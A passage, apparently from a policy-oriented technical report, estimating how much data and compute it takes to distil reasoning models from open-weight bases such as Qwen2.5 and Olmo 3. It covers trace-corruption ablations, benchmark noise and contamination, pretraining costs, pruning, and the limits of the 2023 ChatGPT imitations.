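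The quality of the solutions mattered too. For 500 of the problems, the group sorted solutions into five grades of quality and trained a model on each grade. The models trained on the best and worst grades scored about 15 points apart on AIME. In another test, they used R1's solutions throughout and varied only the problems. Training on 500 past AIME problems gave 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than training on 500 easy ones.

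LIMO's claim to beat much larger datasets is weaker. In its comparison, the same student model averaged 81.3% on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier contest) and MATH-500 when trained on LIMO's 817 examples, and 70.4% when trained on OpenThoughts-114k, a public set of 114,000 R1 samples. But Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), who built the larger set, report in *OpenThoughts* that their own 32-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 83.7% on those three tests. The training and test settings evidently differed. By the builders' figures, 817 examples roughly matched 114,000 without beating them, which is still a striking result.

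### What the student learns from a trace

If a student model already has the knowledge it needs, it should be able to learn from traces whose facts are wrong. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's early reasoning model, then repeating the training with deliberately damaged versions of the traces.

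Some alterations changed the content of the traces but kept the order of the argument. The group swapped in traces that ended in wrong answers, replaced digits with random ones, or removed sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but". Other alterations broke up the structure. A language model split each trace into steps, which the group then shuffled, deleted, or replaced with steps from other problems. The final written solution stayed in place.

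| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Intact and correct | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits random | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All "wait"-type sentences removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
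| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps taken from other problems | 10.0 | 44.5 |

A student trained on traces in which most digits were nonsense kept more than half of the average gain, while one trained on traces with shuffled steps lost all of it, even though each step was sound. The second student learned to imitate the style of reasoning without the substance. Over 92% of its responses began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

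Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. Their results support this for contest mathematics and this student, up to the point where every digit is random. But they don't justify extending the conclusion to subjects the student doesn't know. A model that can already add can ignore a wrong sum, but it can't correct a false statement about a chemical it has never read about.

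Some of the improvement also comes from using more computation at inference. The student wrote an average of 825 tokens per AIME problem before training and 15,902 after. When Li and colleagues trained it on short human-style solutions instead, its AIME score fell to 13.3%. Guha and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed the passages of self-reflection from 12,000 of their own traces. The average trace shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 300, and the student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%.

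Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned student with the same model before fine-tuning. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, a student trained on 17,000 R1 samples did about as well in one attempt as the original did in 2 to 16 attempts when a perfect judge picked out the right answer. The original could evidently solve many of these problems some of the time. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of them even with eight attempts, and the same fine-tuning barely helped it. A developer can therefore vet a student with little compute by sampling it several times on the target problems. If it almost never succeeds, a small set of traces probably won't change that.

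Training can also use less memory. Li and colleagues used LoRA to update under 5% of the parameters and got scores close to those from full fine-tuning. A 32-billion-parameter student trained this way needs 64 GB for its frozen parameters, plus working memory, well below the 512 GB that full training needs.

### Small students and larger datasets

The same 1,000 examples do much less for small models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, compared students of several sizes trained on the original s1 set, on s1.1, and on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. These are their AIME 2024 scores:

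| Student size | s1 traces (Gemini) | s1.1 traces (R1) | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.7 | – | 40.0 |
| 3 billion | 6.7 | 13.3 | – |
| 7 billion | 10.0 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| 14 billion | 23.3 | 30.0 | 58.6 |
| 32 billion | 36.7 | 43.3 | 83.3 |

On the easier MATH problems, the gap narrows as the student model gets larger. The s1 student scored 42.6% to DeepSeek's 81.8% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 87.0% to 91.4% at 32 billion.

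The comparison overstates the effect of the extra data because DeepSeek started its two smallest students from Qwen's specialist mathematics models, whereas the s1 students started from general-purpose ones. Small students also had trouble with long traces. Getting stuck in a loop caused more than 60% of the MATH-500 errors made by the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. In one response, it wrote "wait" 577 times and never gave an answer.

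Guha and colleagues tested the effect of more data most thoroughly. They ran over 1,000 experiments to find the best recipe for training a 7-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then scaled that recipe up to 1.2 million examples.

| Test | Before training | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
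| MATH-500 | 70.6 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 23.7 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (2023–24 problems) | 33.0 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

MATH-500 scores hardly changed after the first 100,000 examples, but AIME scores rose another 12 to 15 points and programming scores another 21. Someone who looked only at MATH-500 would think a small dataset was enough.

A small group could still run this larger recipe. Training the 7-billion-parameter student for five passes over traces of about 11,600 tokens each takes around 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 640 times as much as s1 took. This would take five to seven days on 16 H100s, depending on how much compute attention adds.

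More data can also partly make up for a weaker base model, which counts against the strong form of the LIMO hypothesis. Li and colleagues saw almost no improvement in Llama-3.1-8B after training it on 17,000 samples. With 100,000 samples, Guha and colleagues raised the instruction-tuned version of that model from 4.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 43.2% to 83.8% on MATH-500. It still scored below the Qwen student on both. A thousand examples seem to be enough when the base model already has most of the ability it needs, and a less prepared model needs a hundred times as many.

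### The choice of teacher

Guha and colleagues also found that the stronger model isn't always the better teacher. They trained students on sets of 31,600 examples, changing only the model that generated the traces. Students of QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored about two points higher on average than students of R1, although R1 itself beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on an Indian engineering entrance exam. Students of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus did far worse than either group.

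Changing the teacher can have a large effect on the student's scores, even with the same s1 questions. With traces from R1 instead of Gemini, the 32-billion-parameter student's score rose from 26.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2025 and from 59.6% to 63.6% on GPQA. With traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time, the student scored 51.5% on GPQA and 40.0% on AIME 2024, where it scored 56.7% with either of the other teachers.

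This is good news for groups that can't use the best models, since a freely available teacher with a twentieth of R1's parameters worked slightly better than R1. The best teacher may depend on the student, and *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) examines this with newer teachers and with base models from both the Qwen and Llama families.

Some of the usual precautions also turned out to be optional. Throwing out wrong answers did not improve Guha and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter students, though it raised their 32-billion-parameter model's score by about two points. The 7-billion-parameter result fits what Li and colleagues saw with wrong-answer traces. Sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as finding 16 times as many questions. Choosing harder questions raised scores by 4 to 6 points over choosing at random, so the selection in s1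 and LIMO was probably worth some of the effort.

### How far to trust the scores

Most of these claims rest on AIME, which has 30 problems a year. If a model solves each problem half the time, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. A difference of two or three problems, such as the gain from budget forcing, could therefore be due to chance.

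Real measurements are at least this noisy. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models, including the 7-billion-parameter s1.1, 20 times each with different random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 5 to 15 points. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on different hardware changed its AIME score by 8 points. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B scored from 30% to 70% on AIME 2025, depending on the run.

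The results above include different scores for the same model. Muennighoff and colleagues report 26.7% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before training, while Ye and colleagues report 16.5%. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B scored 55.5% in DeepSeek's tests, 51.3% in Guha and colleagues' and 36.7% in Zhang and colleagues', where it scored below the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Averaging over repeated runs helps a good deal, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* averages eight attempts per problem, and changing the seed moved two small models' AIME scores by less than five points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions, many of the gains from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared, but those from supervised fine-tuning remained.

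Averaging can't fix contamination, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by showing models only the beginning of each problem. Given the first 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered about 31% of MATH-500 in one setting, compared with 69% when it saw the whole problem. Guessing might explain a few of those answers, but is unlikely to explain so many. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen models could often complete cut-off problems from older tests but not from AIME 2025, and that a small Llama model could hardly complete any.

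Contamination would inflate the thousand-example results in particular. If a student model has partly memorised the test, a little training in writing long answers might be enough to get it to reproduce the solutions, which would look just like latent reasoning ability. Contamination might also explain part of the difference between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5.

The cleanest check for memorised answers is an exam held after the student model's release. *Seirênes* (2026) points out that AIME 2025 meets this condition for Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024, but AIME 2024 does not. The original s1 model scored 26.7% on the 2025 exam, less than half its 2024 score. But s1.1, trained from the same student on the same 1,000 questions, scored 60.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues had chosen those questions before the exam took place, so memorised answers can't explain that score, although it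 is one result on 30 problems.

The evidence for larger datasets is firmer. Training on 100,000 examples raised the AIME 2025 score of Guha and colleagues' Llama student from 0.3% to 30.3%, averaged over ten runs. Llama is also the model family that showed little sign of having been trained on even the older tests.

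## What the student already cost: the Qwen and Olmo base models

Most of the students in these experiments started from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each size is available as a base model or with Alibaba's post-training, and five of the seven carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Fine-tuning these models into reasoning models takes minutes or days on two servers, while pretraining them would have taken the same servers years.

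### The bill for Qwen2.5

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the pretraining data as 18 trillion tokens, compared with 7 trillion for the previous generation. Alibaba's wording elsewhere, which the *synthetic pretraining tracker* quotes, is "up to 18 trillion tokens", so some of the models may have had a little less. Assuming the full amount, the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually has 32.5 billion, needed

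6 × 32.5 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Qwen2.5 size | Pretraining FLOP | Pretraining on 16 H100s at 40% | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 10 months | 3.4 hours |
| 7 billion | 8 × 10²³ | 4 years | 16 hours |
| 14 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 years | 32 hours |
| 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | over 17 years | 3 days |

DeepSeek's two smallest Qwen students started from versions with extra training in mathematics, which added to the compute already spent on them. Its largest student started from Llama 3.3 70B. *Ministral 3* (2026) puts Llama 3's pretraining at 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining a 70B model on that many tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than 31 years on the two servers.

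The ratio of pretraining compute to fine-tuning compute depends only on the number of tokens used in each, because both grow in proportion to model size. Alibaba's 18 trillion pretraining tokens are about 2,100 times the 8.6 billion in DeepSeek's two epochs of fine-tuning, and about 770,000 times the 23.5 million in s1's five. Even the 1.2-million-example recipe of Guha and colleagues took only 1/260 of the compute used to pretrain its base model.

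### Checking the arithmetic

Alibaba has not said how many chip-hours Qwen2.5 took to train, but other developers have published their figures. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit that releases its data, code and intermediate models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. That is about 977,000 H100-hours.

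Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports 24 days of training on 384 H100s for its 3-billion-parameter model. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports 12,000 to 15,000 hours for a 7-billion-parameter research model trained on only 140 billion tokens.

| Base model | Training FLOP | Estimate for 16 H100s at 40% | Disclosed H100-hours | The same hours on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
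| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 years | 977,000 | 7 years |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2.0 × 10²³ | 1 year | 221,000 | 19 months |
| 7B research model | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 11 days | 12,000–15,000 | 31–39 days |

The estimates have the right order of magnitude but are all too low. Olmo 3's chips ran at 41% of their peak while working. Crashes, restarts and other engineering problems took up about a fifth of the time, which brings the average down to 30%. SmolLM3 averaged 26%. Two servers would have fewer breakdowns than a thousand chips, so 40% may be reasonable for a small cluster, but the times in the Qwen table are probably minimums.

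Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole project cost $2.75 million, based on 56 days on the 1,024-chip cluster at $2 per chip-hour. About 47 of those days went to the base model. Scaling the chip-hours up to Qwen2.5-32B's 18 trillion tokens gives an estimate of about $6.4 million for its pretraining at the same price. s1's fine-tuning run would cost $14 at that price.

The other nine days went to post-training, a far larger share than the ratios above suggest. The team tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, and then ran preference training and reinforcement learning. Just one of the four fine-tuning runs would take 24 days on 16 H100s. Copying a published recipe takes little compute because someone else has already found settings that work.

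Pretraining needs trial runs too. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 used more than 160,000 chip-hours on top of the final run. The team also had to restart that run after a trillion tokens. On 16 chips, the experiments would take more than a year, and training on the lost trillion tokens would take about seven weeks.

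### Fewer tokens, fewer active parameters

Olmo 3 was pretrained on less than a third as many tokens as Qwen2.5, which had 18 trillion. Ettinger and colleagues found the 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model slightly behind its Qwen counterpart in mathematics (61.9 against 64.7) and further behind in programming (39.7 against 48.3) and science questions (74.5 against 82.2). After post-training, a later version of Olmo scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, against 56.3% for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B in the same tests. On GPQA, Olmo scored lower, with 57.5% against 61.8%. So a group doesn't need to pretrain on 18 trillion tokens to get a good student for mathematics, though training on as many tokens as Olmo would still take seven years on two servers.

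Small models also seem to show steeply diminishing returns. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a 135-million-parameter model trained on 13 billion tokens using one chip. It averaged 41.5% on six tests, compared with 47.7% for a Hugging Face model of the same size trained on 600 billion tokens and 49.2% for that model's successor, trained on 2 trillion. The paper warns against reading too much into such comparisons, because the models also differ in data and design, and random guessing earns part of every score.

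Developers keep adding tokens anyway, because a better small model is cheaper to run than a big one. Vector Engineering Lab reported in weekly notes from spring 2026 that Liquid AI trained its 350-million-parameter LFM2.5 on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter. That still took only 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, or three and a half months on 16 H100s. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model that the Chinese video company Bilibili trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, which would take two months on the same hardware.

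Larger models take much longer to train. Alibaba trained Qwen3, its 2025 model family, on 36 trillion tokens. Training a 27-billion-parameter model like the August 2026 Qwen3.8 on that many tokens would take 29 years on two servers.

The lowest recent cost claim comes from *Puro-2B* (2026), which calls its 2-billion-parameter model a "Poor Lab's Qwen2-1.5B" and puts the cost at under $5,090 on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. At Olmo's H100 price, that money would rent 16 H100s for about a week. Training Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B on its 7 trillion tokens would take the same 16 GPUs nearly four months. If the two models are comparable, matching a small base model from 2024 has become very cheap. But current small base models, such as Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, are harder to match.

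A mixture-of-experts design also reduces training compute, which depends on the number of active parameters. A model with 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active could train on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens using 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That would take the two servers about three years, on the optimistic assumption that they run as efficiently as they would on a dense model.

A programme that only wanted the lowest loss for its compute would train a larger model on far less text. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. A year on 16 H100s provides about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model of about 41 billion parameters on 0.8 trillion tokens by that rule. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Today's data is much better, but the resulting model would still be far behind the base models used in s1 and LIMO. LIMO compared two Qwen generations and found that the older model gained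 far less from the same examples, which suggests that the difference would matter.

### Shrinking a larger model

A group could prune a larger model, removing the parts that contribute least, and then retrain what remains instead of pretraining from scratch. Pruning can remove whole layers, narrow every layer, or set individual parameters to zero.

The French company Mistral built its Ministral 3 base models this way, and *Ministral 3* describes the method. Mistral started with a 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral Small 3.1, and dropped the layers that changed their input least. It then narrowed the remaining layers, which left 14 billion parameters, and retrained this smaller model to match the original's next-token probabilities. Mistral pruned the 14-billion-parameter model to 8 billion, then pruned that one to 3 billion, retraining each time with the 24-billion-parameter model as the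 teacher.

The company says this took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. The 14-billion-parameter model beat Qwen3 14B on MATH (67.6 to 62.0) and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall (74.9 to 70.3). It came within two points of Qwen3 14B on MMLU-Redux, a broad exam. As the models shrank, they mainly lost factual knowledge. The parent scored 79.3 on TriviaQA, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 59.2.

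Each token takes 6 × 14 billion FLOP to train the 14-billion-parameter student and 2 × 24 billion FLOP to run the teacher. For 1 to 3 trillion tokens, the total is 1.3 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or eight months to two years on 16 H100s. Training Qwen3 14B on the same GPUs would take 15 years.

Earlier work at the chipmaker Nvidia pointed the same way. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model, pruned from a 15-billion-parameter one, performed about as well as Llama 3 8B after far less training. For *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), which halved the size of Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia ran the retraining on 256 H100s, far more than two servers hold.

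How much of the benefit really comes from the larger model? Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter parent that they had pretrained on 200 billion tokens. They halved it by several methods and retrained each result on 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained models of the same shape from scratch, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. These are average scores on eight tests of common sense, science and reading:

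| What the pruning removed | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron depth) | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Width (Minitron width) | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Width (FLAP) | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Layers and width (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Individual parameters (Wanda) | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

A group that can download the parent needs only the 50 billion tokens of retraining, about two and a half days on 16 H100s, and gains 4 to 9 points over starting from scratch, but a group that has to train the parent gains little or nothing. Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch can catch up with methods that prune whole layers or widths, though two of the four such methods kept a lead of about a point. Pruning individual parameters kept its advantage over training from scratch, but it barely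 speeds up the resulting model on ordinary hardware.

The comparison also matched tokens rather than computation. The parent was nearly twice the student's size, so the pruned route took about 60% more FLOP than training from scratch on all 250 billion tokens.

The head start also shrank with more retraining and deeper cuts, and it almost disappeared when Xu and colleagues removed 81% of the parameters. A programme can't expect to cut a tiny model out of a huge one in a single step and keep most of the larger model's ability.

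Pruning can go further if the student needs only one narrow skill. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) alternately pruned Qwen3-32B and retrained it to sort financial headlines into 35 categories. With only 16% of the model left, it still did the task reasonably well. Its general knowledge collapsed much sooner, although training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its labels restored some of it. One pass over the 2.6-billion-token training set at the smallest size takes about half a day on 16 H100s, including the teacher's computation. Sorting headlines is an easy task, however, and it is doubtful that a model pruned this far could do long technical work.

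### Text written by a teacher

A teacher can also write some of the pretraining text. Alibaba had two 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 models write mathematics, code and factual material for Qwen2.5, and Hugging Face included reasoning datasets in the last stage of SmolLM3's pretraining. These base models had therefore gone through some distillation before anyone fine-tuned them on R1's traces. Teacher-written text isn't essential, since Meta says it pretrained Llama 3.1 without any text from other language models.

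Training on text written by a teacher does not obviously reduce the computation needed to make a base model. A teacher with 37 billion active parameters uses 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to generate one token, four times what a 3-billion-parameter student uses to train on it. Generating a trillion tokens on 16 H100s would take this teacher four and a half months in theory, and probably several times longer in practice. A teacher with 3 billion active parameters would take 11 days in theory. The method saves computation only if the student then needs far less text, and both Alibaba and Hugging Face added the teacher's text to trillions of ordinary tokens instead of replacing them.

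### When distillation beats ordinary pretraining

A student that trains on a teacher's probabilities also sees which other tokens were plausible, so it should learn more from the same text than in ordinary pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues worked out when this is worth the computation. With the standard approximations, their count is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T,

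where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T the number the teacher trained on. The terms stand for training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and pretraining the teacher.

Whether the last two terms count depends on what the group already has. Suppose it distils Olmo 3 32B into a new 3-billion-parameter model, using 1 trillion tokens:

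| What the group has to pay for | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Student only (someone has stored the teacher's probabilities) | 1.8 × 10²² | 1 month |
| Student and running the teacher | 8.2 × 10²² | 5 months |
| Student and pretraining the teacher, with stored probabilities | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 years |
| Student, running the teacher and pretraining it | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |

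If the group had to supply all the compute itself, it could use the same 1.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain the small model directly on 63 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as SmolLM3 had. This is why distillation is worse than direct pretraining when the teacher has to be trained for a single student. Training a teacher can still be worthwhile if it will serve many students or is useful in its own right.

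Even a free teacher is an advantage only up to a point. For ordinary pretraining, the study models the loss as

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable, and the other letters are fitted constants. The second part shrinks as the model gets more parameters N and more tokens D. The loss of a distilled student follows a similar formula, but with the teacher's loss in place of E, and with a penalty that grows when the teacher is too far ahead for the student to imitate. The teacher's loss is always above E. With few tokens, the student gains from the teacher's richer signal, but with enough of them, the teacher's own errors hold it back and ordinary pretraining catches up.

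The formula predicted the losses of the study's models to within about 1%, but none of them trained on more than 512 billion tokens. *Ministral 3* confirms at a larger scale that a stronger model can be a worse teacher. During pretraining, Mistral Medium 3 was a worse teacher than Mistral Small 3.1, a much weaker model, even when the comparison ignored the extra compute needed to run it. In post-training, the stronger teacher was better. Using a post-trained teacher also improved the student's mathematics and code, but hardly affected its factual knowledge.

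### With and without a downloaded base

A hidden programme that can download Qwen2.5, Olmo 3 or a newer model pays nothing for pretraining. DeepSeek's six students, s1, LIMO and the OpenThoughts models all depend on this. So do the pruning results, because pruning takes little compute only for someone who already has the parent model. A programme with access to a hosted teacher still needs a base model, because reasoning traces are useless without a student that can learn from them.

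Withholding base models while publishing the finished ones would change little. Alibaba released no base version of Qwen3 32B, as Ettinger and colleagues note, but a group can fine-tune the finished model instead, as s1 and LIMO did with Qwen2.5.

Without any published model, the programme would have to do all the pretraining itself. Training a student like s1 on 16 H100s would then take over 17 years instead of 26 minutes. SmolLM3, which Hugging Face pretrained from scratch, is a better guide to what such a group could manage. Pretraining it on two servers would take 19 months, plus perhaps another year of experiments.

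Hugging Face then trained it on 140 billion tokens of reasoning traces and about 8 billion of fine-tuning data, another five days of training at 40% of peak speed. The resulting model scored 36.7% on AIME 2025 and 41.7% on GPQA Diamond. Many of those traces came from R1 and Qwen3-32B, so a group without access to a stronger model's output would probably do worse.

A rule against publishing models would mainly affect future ones, because copies of the existing ones are everywhere and easy to hide. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the weights of Qwen3.8-27B at 52 GiB, or 29 GiB in an 8-bit version, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A programme with a copy could keep fine-tuning it for years after a ban, but it would have to pay for pretraining if it wanted a better base model.

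## Skills beyond mathematics: from ChatGPT imitations to web agents

Most of the student models described so far were trained and tested on mathematics and programming problems. A hidden programme might also want a model with knowledge of a technical field or the ability to carry out a long task on a computer. Some of these skills transfer better than others, and the first attempts to copy a chatbot's whole range of abilities looked far more successful than they were.

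### The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on text written by OpenAI's models. The best known of the resulting models were Alpaca, from Stanford, and Vicuna. Vicuna's developers reported that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, checked this by building their own imitations. They collected about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and about 37,000 answers from other public sources, then fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. The largest run needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or half an hour on 16 H100s.

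Crowd workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, programming and factual recall, the imitations did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and adding more data didn't help. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

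The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the imitation 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation explained a reinforcement-learning algorithm in the same layout as ChatGPT, but the whole explanation was wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors. GPT-4 seems to have missed them too, since its ratings followed the same pattern.

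Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20% to 27%. They argue that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that a little fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that knowledge. In their tests, a larger base model helped far more than extra imitation data.

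The models distilled from R1 are consistent with this, even though their mathematics scores rose enormously and a confident tone doesn't raise AIME scores. They had much better base models than LLaMA and trained mostly on two subjects, so they were closer to the narrow imitations that had already worked in 2023. They also learned from full reasoning traces, which ChatGPT's answers mostly lacked.

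### Ordinary answers and reasoning traces at equal compute

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) measured what the traces add by using one teacher for both kinds of data. The teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba with a reasoning mode that users can turn off. They collected an ordinary answer and a reasoning trace for each of 1.3 million general prompts, then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on one version or the other.

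They tested the students on 18 benchmarks, some multiple-choice and some open-ended. Each cell below lists the score of the student trained on ordinary answers, then the score of the one trained on traces.

| Student size | Mathematics, open-ended | Mathematics, multiple-choice | General, open-ended | General, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 / 22.4 | 28.6 / 29.9 | 24.9 / 41.3 | 49.6 / 43.5 |
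| 1.5 billion | 24.1 / 43.7 | 41.2 / 56.1 | 37.0 / 60.5 | 65.2 / 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 / 55.4 | 60.3 / 70.9 | 52.2 / 64.7 | 72.0 / 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 / 66.3 | 63.9 / 85.7 | 56.4 / 70.4 | 79.1 / 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 / 74.7 | 76.2 / 90.9 | 66.1 / 74.2 | 82.3 / 90.4 |
| Teacher | 92.1 | 94.6 | 84.4 | 95.4 |

Students of a given size almost always do better when trained on traces than on ordinary answers. But traces are 5 to 20 times as long, so training on them takes more compute, and so does running the student afterward. Boizard and colleagues found that the same compute was usually better used on a larger student trained on ordinary answers. On general multiple-choice tests, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on ordinary answers did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces, with a fifth of the training compute.

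Traces were worth their extra compute only on open-ended tasks, and reliably so only in students with at least 7 billion parameters. Further tests in law, programming and physics showed the same difference between open-ended tasks and other formats. The 7-billion threshold is fairly uncertain for training compute, because the paper reports in one place that ordinary answers do better at every size and in another that traces do as well or better from 7 billion. The threshold is better supported for the compute needed to run the student. Small students waste a lot of that compute because they are wrong more often, and wrong answers come with traces 1.5 to 2 times as long as those for correct answers.

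Training only on mathematics traces also damaged small students' other skills. After training on 300,000 traces, the 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 8.2% on general open-ended tasks, compared with 31.8% after training on ordinary answers to the same problems. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the drop was less than two points.

These comparisons leave out pretraining, which is reasonable for a group that downloads its base model. Such a group probably has enough compute to train a larger student on traces. Even if the traces averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 14-billion-parameter student once on all 1.3 million would take about a day on 16 H100s. The group could also train on ordinary answers first and use traces for only the last quarter of the examples, which captured most of the gain.

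### Reasoning without the facts

A contest math problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it, but chemistry and biology questions often depend on facts the student model may never have learned. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure knowledge and reasoning separately.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on R1's traces for 462,000 mathematics problems, for 512,000 questions in science and technology, or for both sets. They then gave the models a kind of open-book exam:

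1. R1 works through a test question and writes a trace.
2. R1 extracts the general facts it relied on, such as definitions and mechanisms, and leaves out anything specific to the question.
3. The student gets the question again with these facts in front of it.

If the student now succeeds, it lacked knowledge rather than reasoning ability. The facts must not give away the answer, so the group reviewed the facts from 300 traces by hand and found no leaks. They also gave the original models facts from the models' own traces, and the scores barely changed.

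The table shows scores on GPQA and on LabBench, a set of questions from biology research.

| Student | GPQA alone | GPQA with R1's facts | LabBench alone | LabBench with R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 35.3 | 47.2 | 32.4 | 41.4 |
| – after mathematics traces | 39.5 | 53.5 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| – after both sets | 40.8 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 |
| Llama 8B before training | 28.1 | 43.6 | 33.6 | 42.3 |
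| – after mathematics traces | 36.2 | 53.8 | 34.8 | 45.6 |
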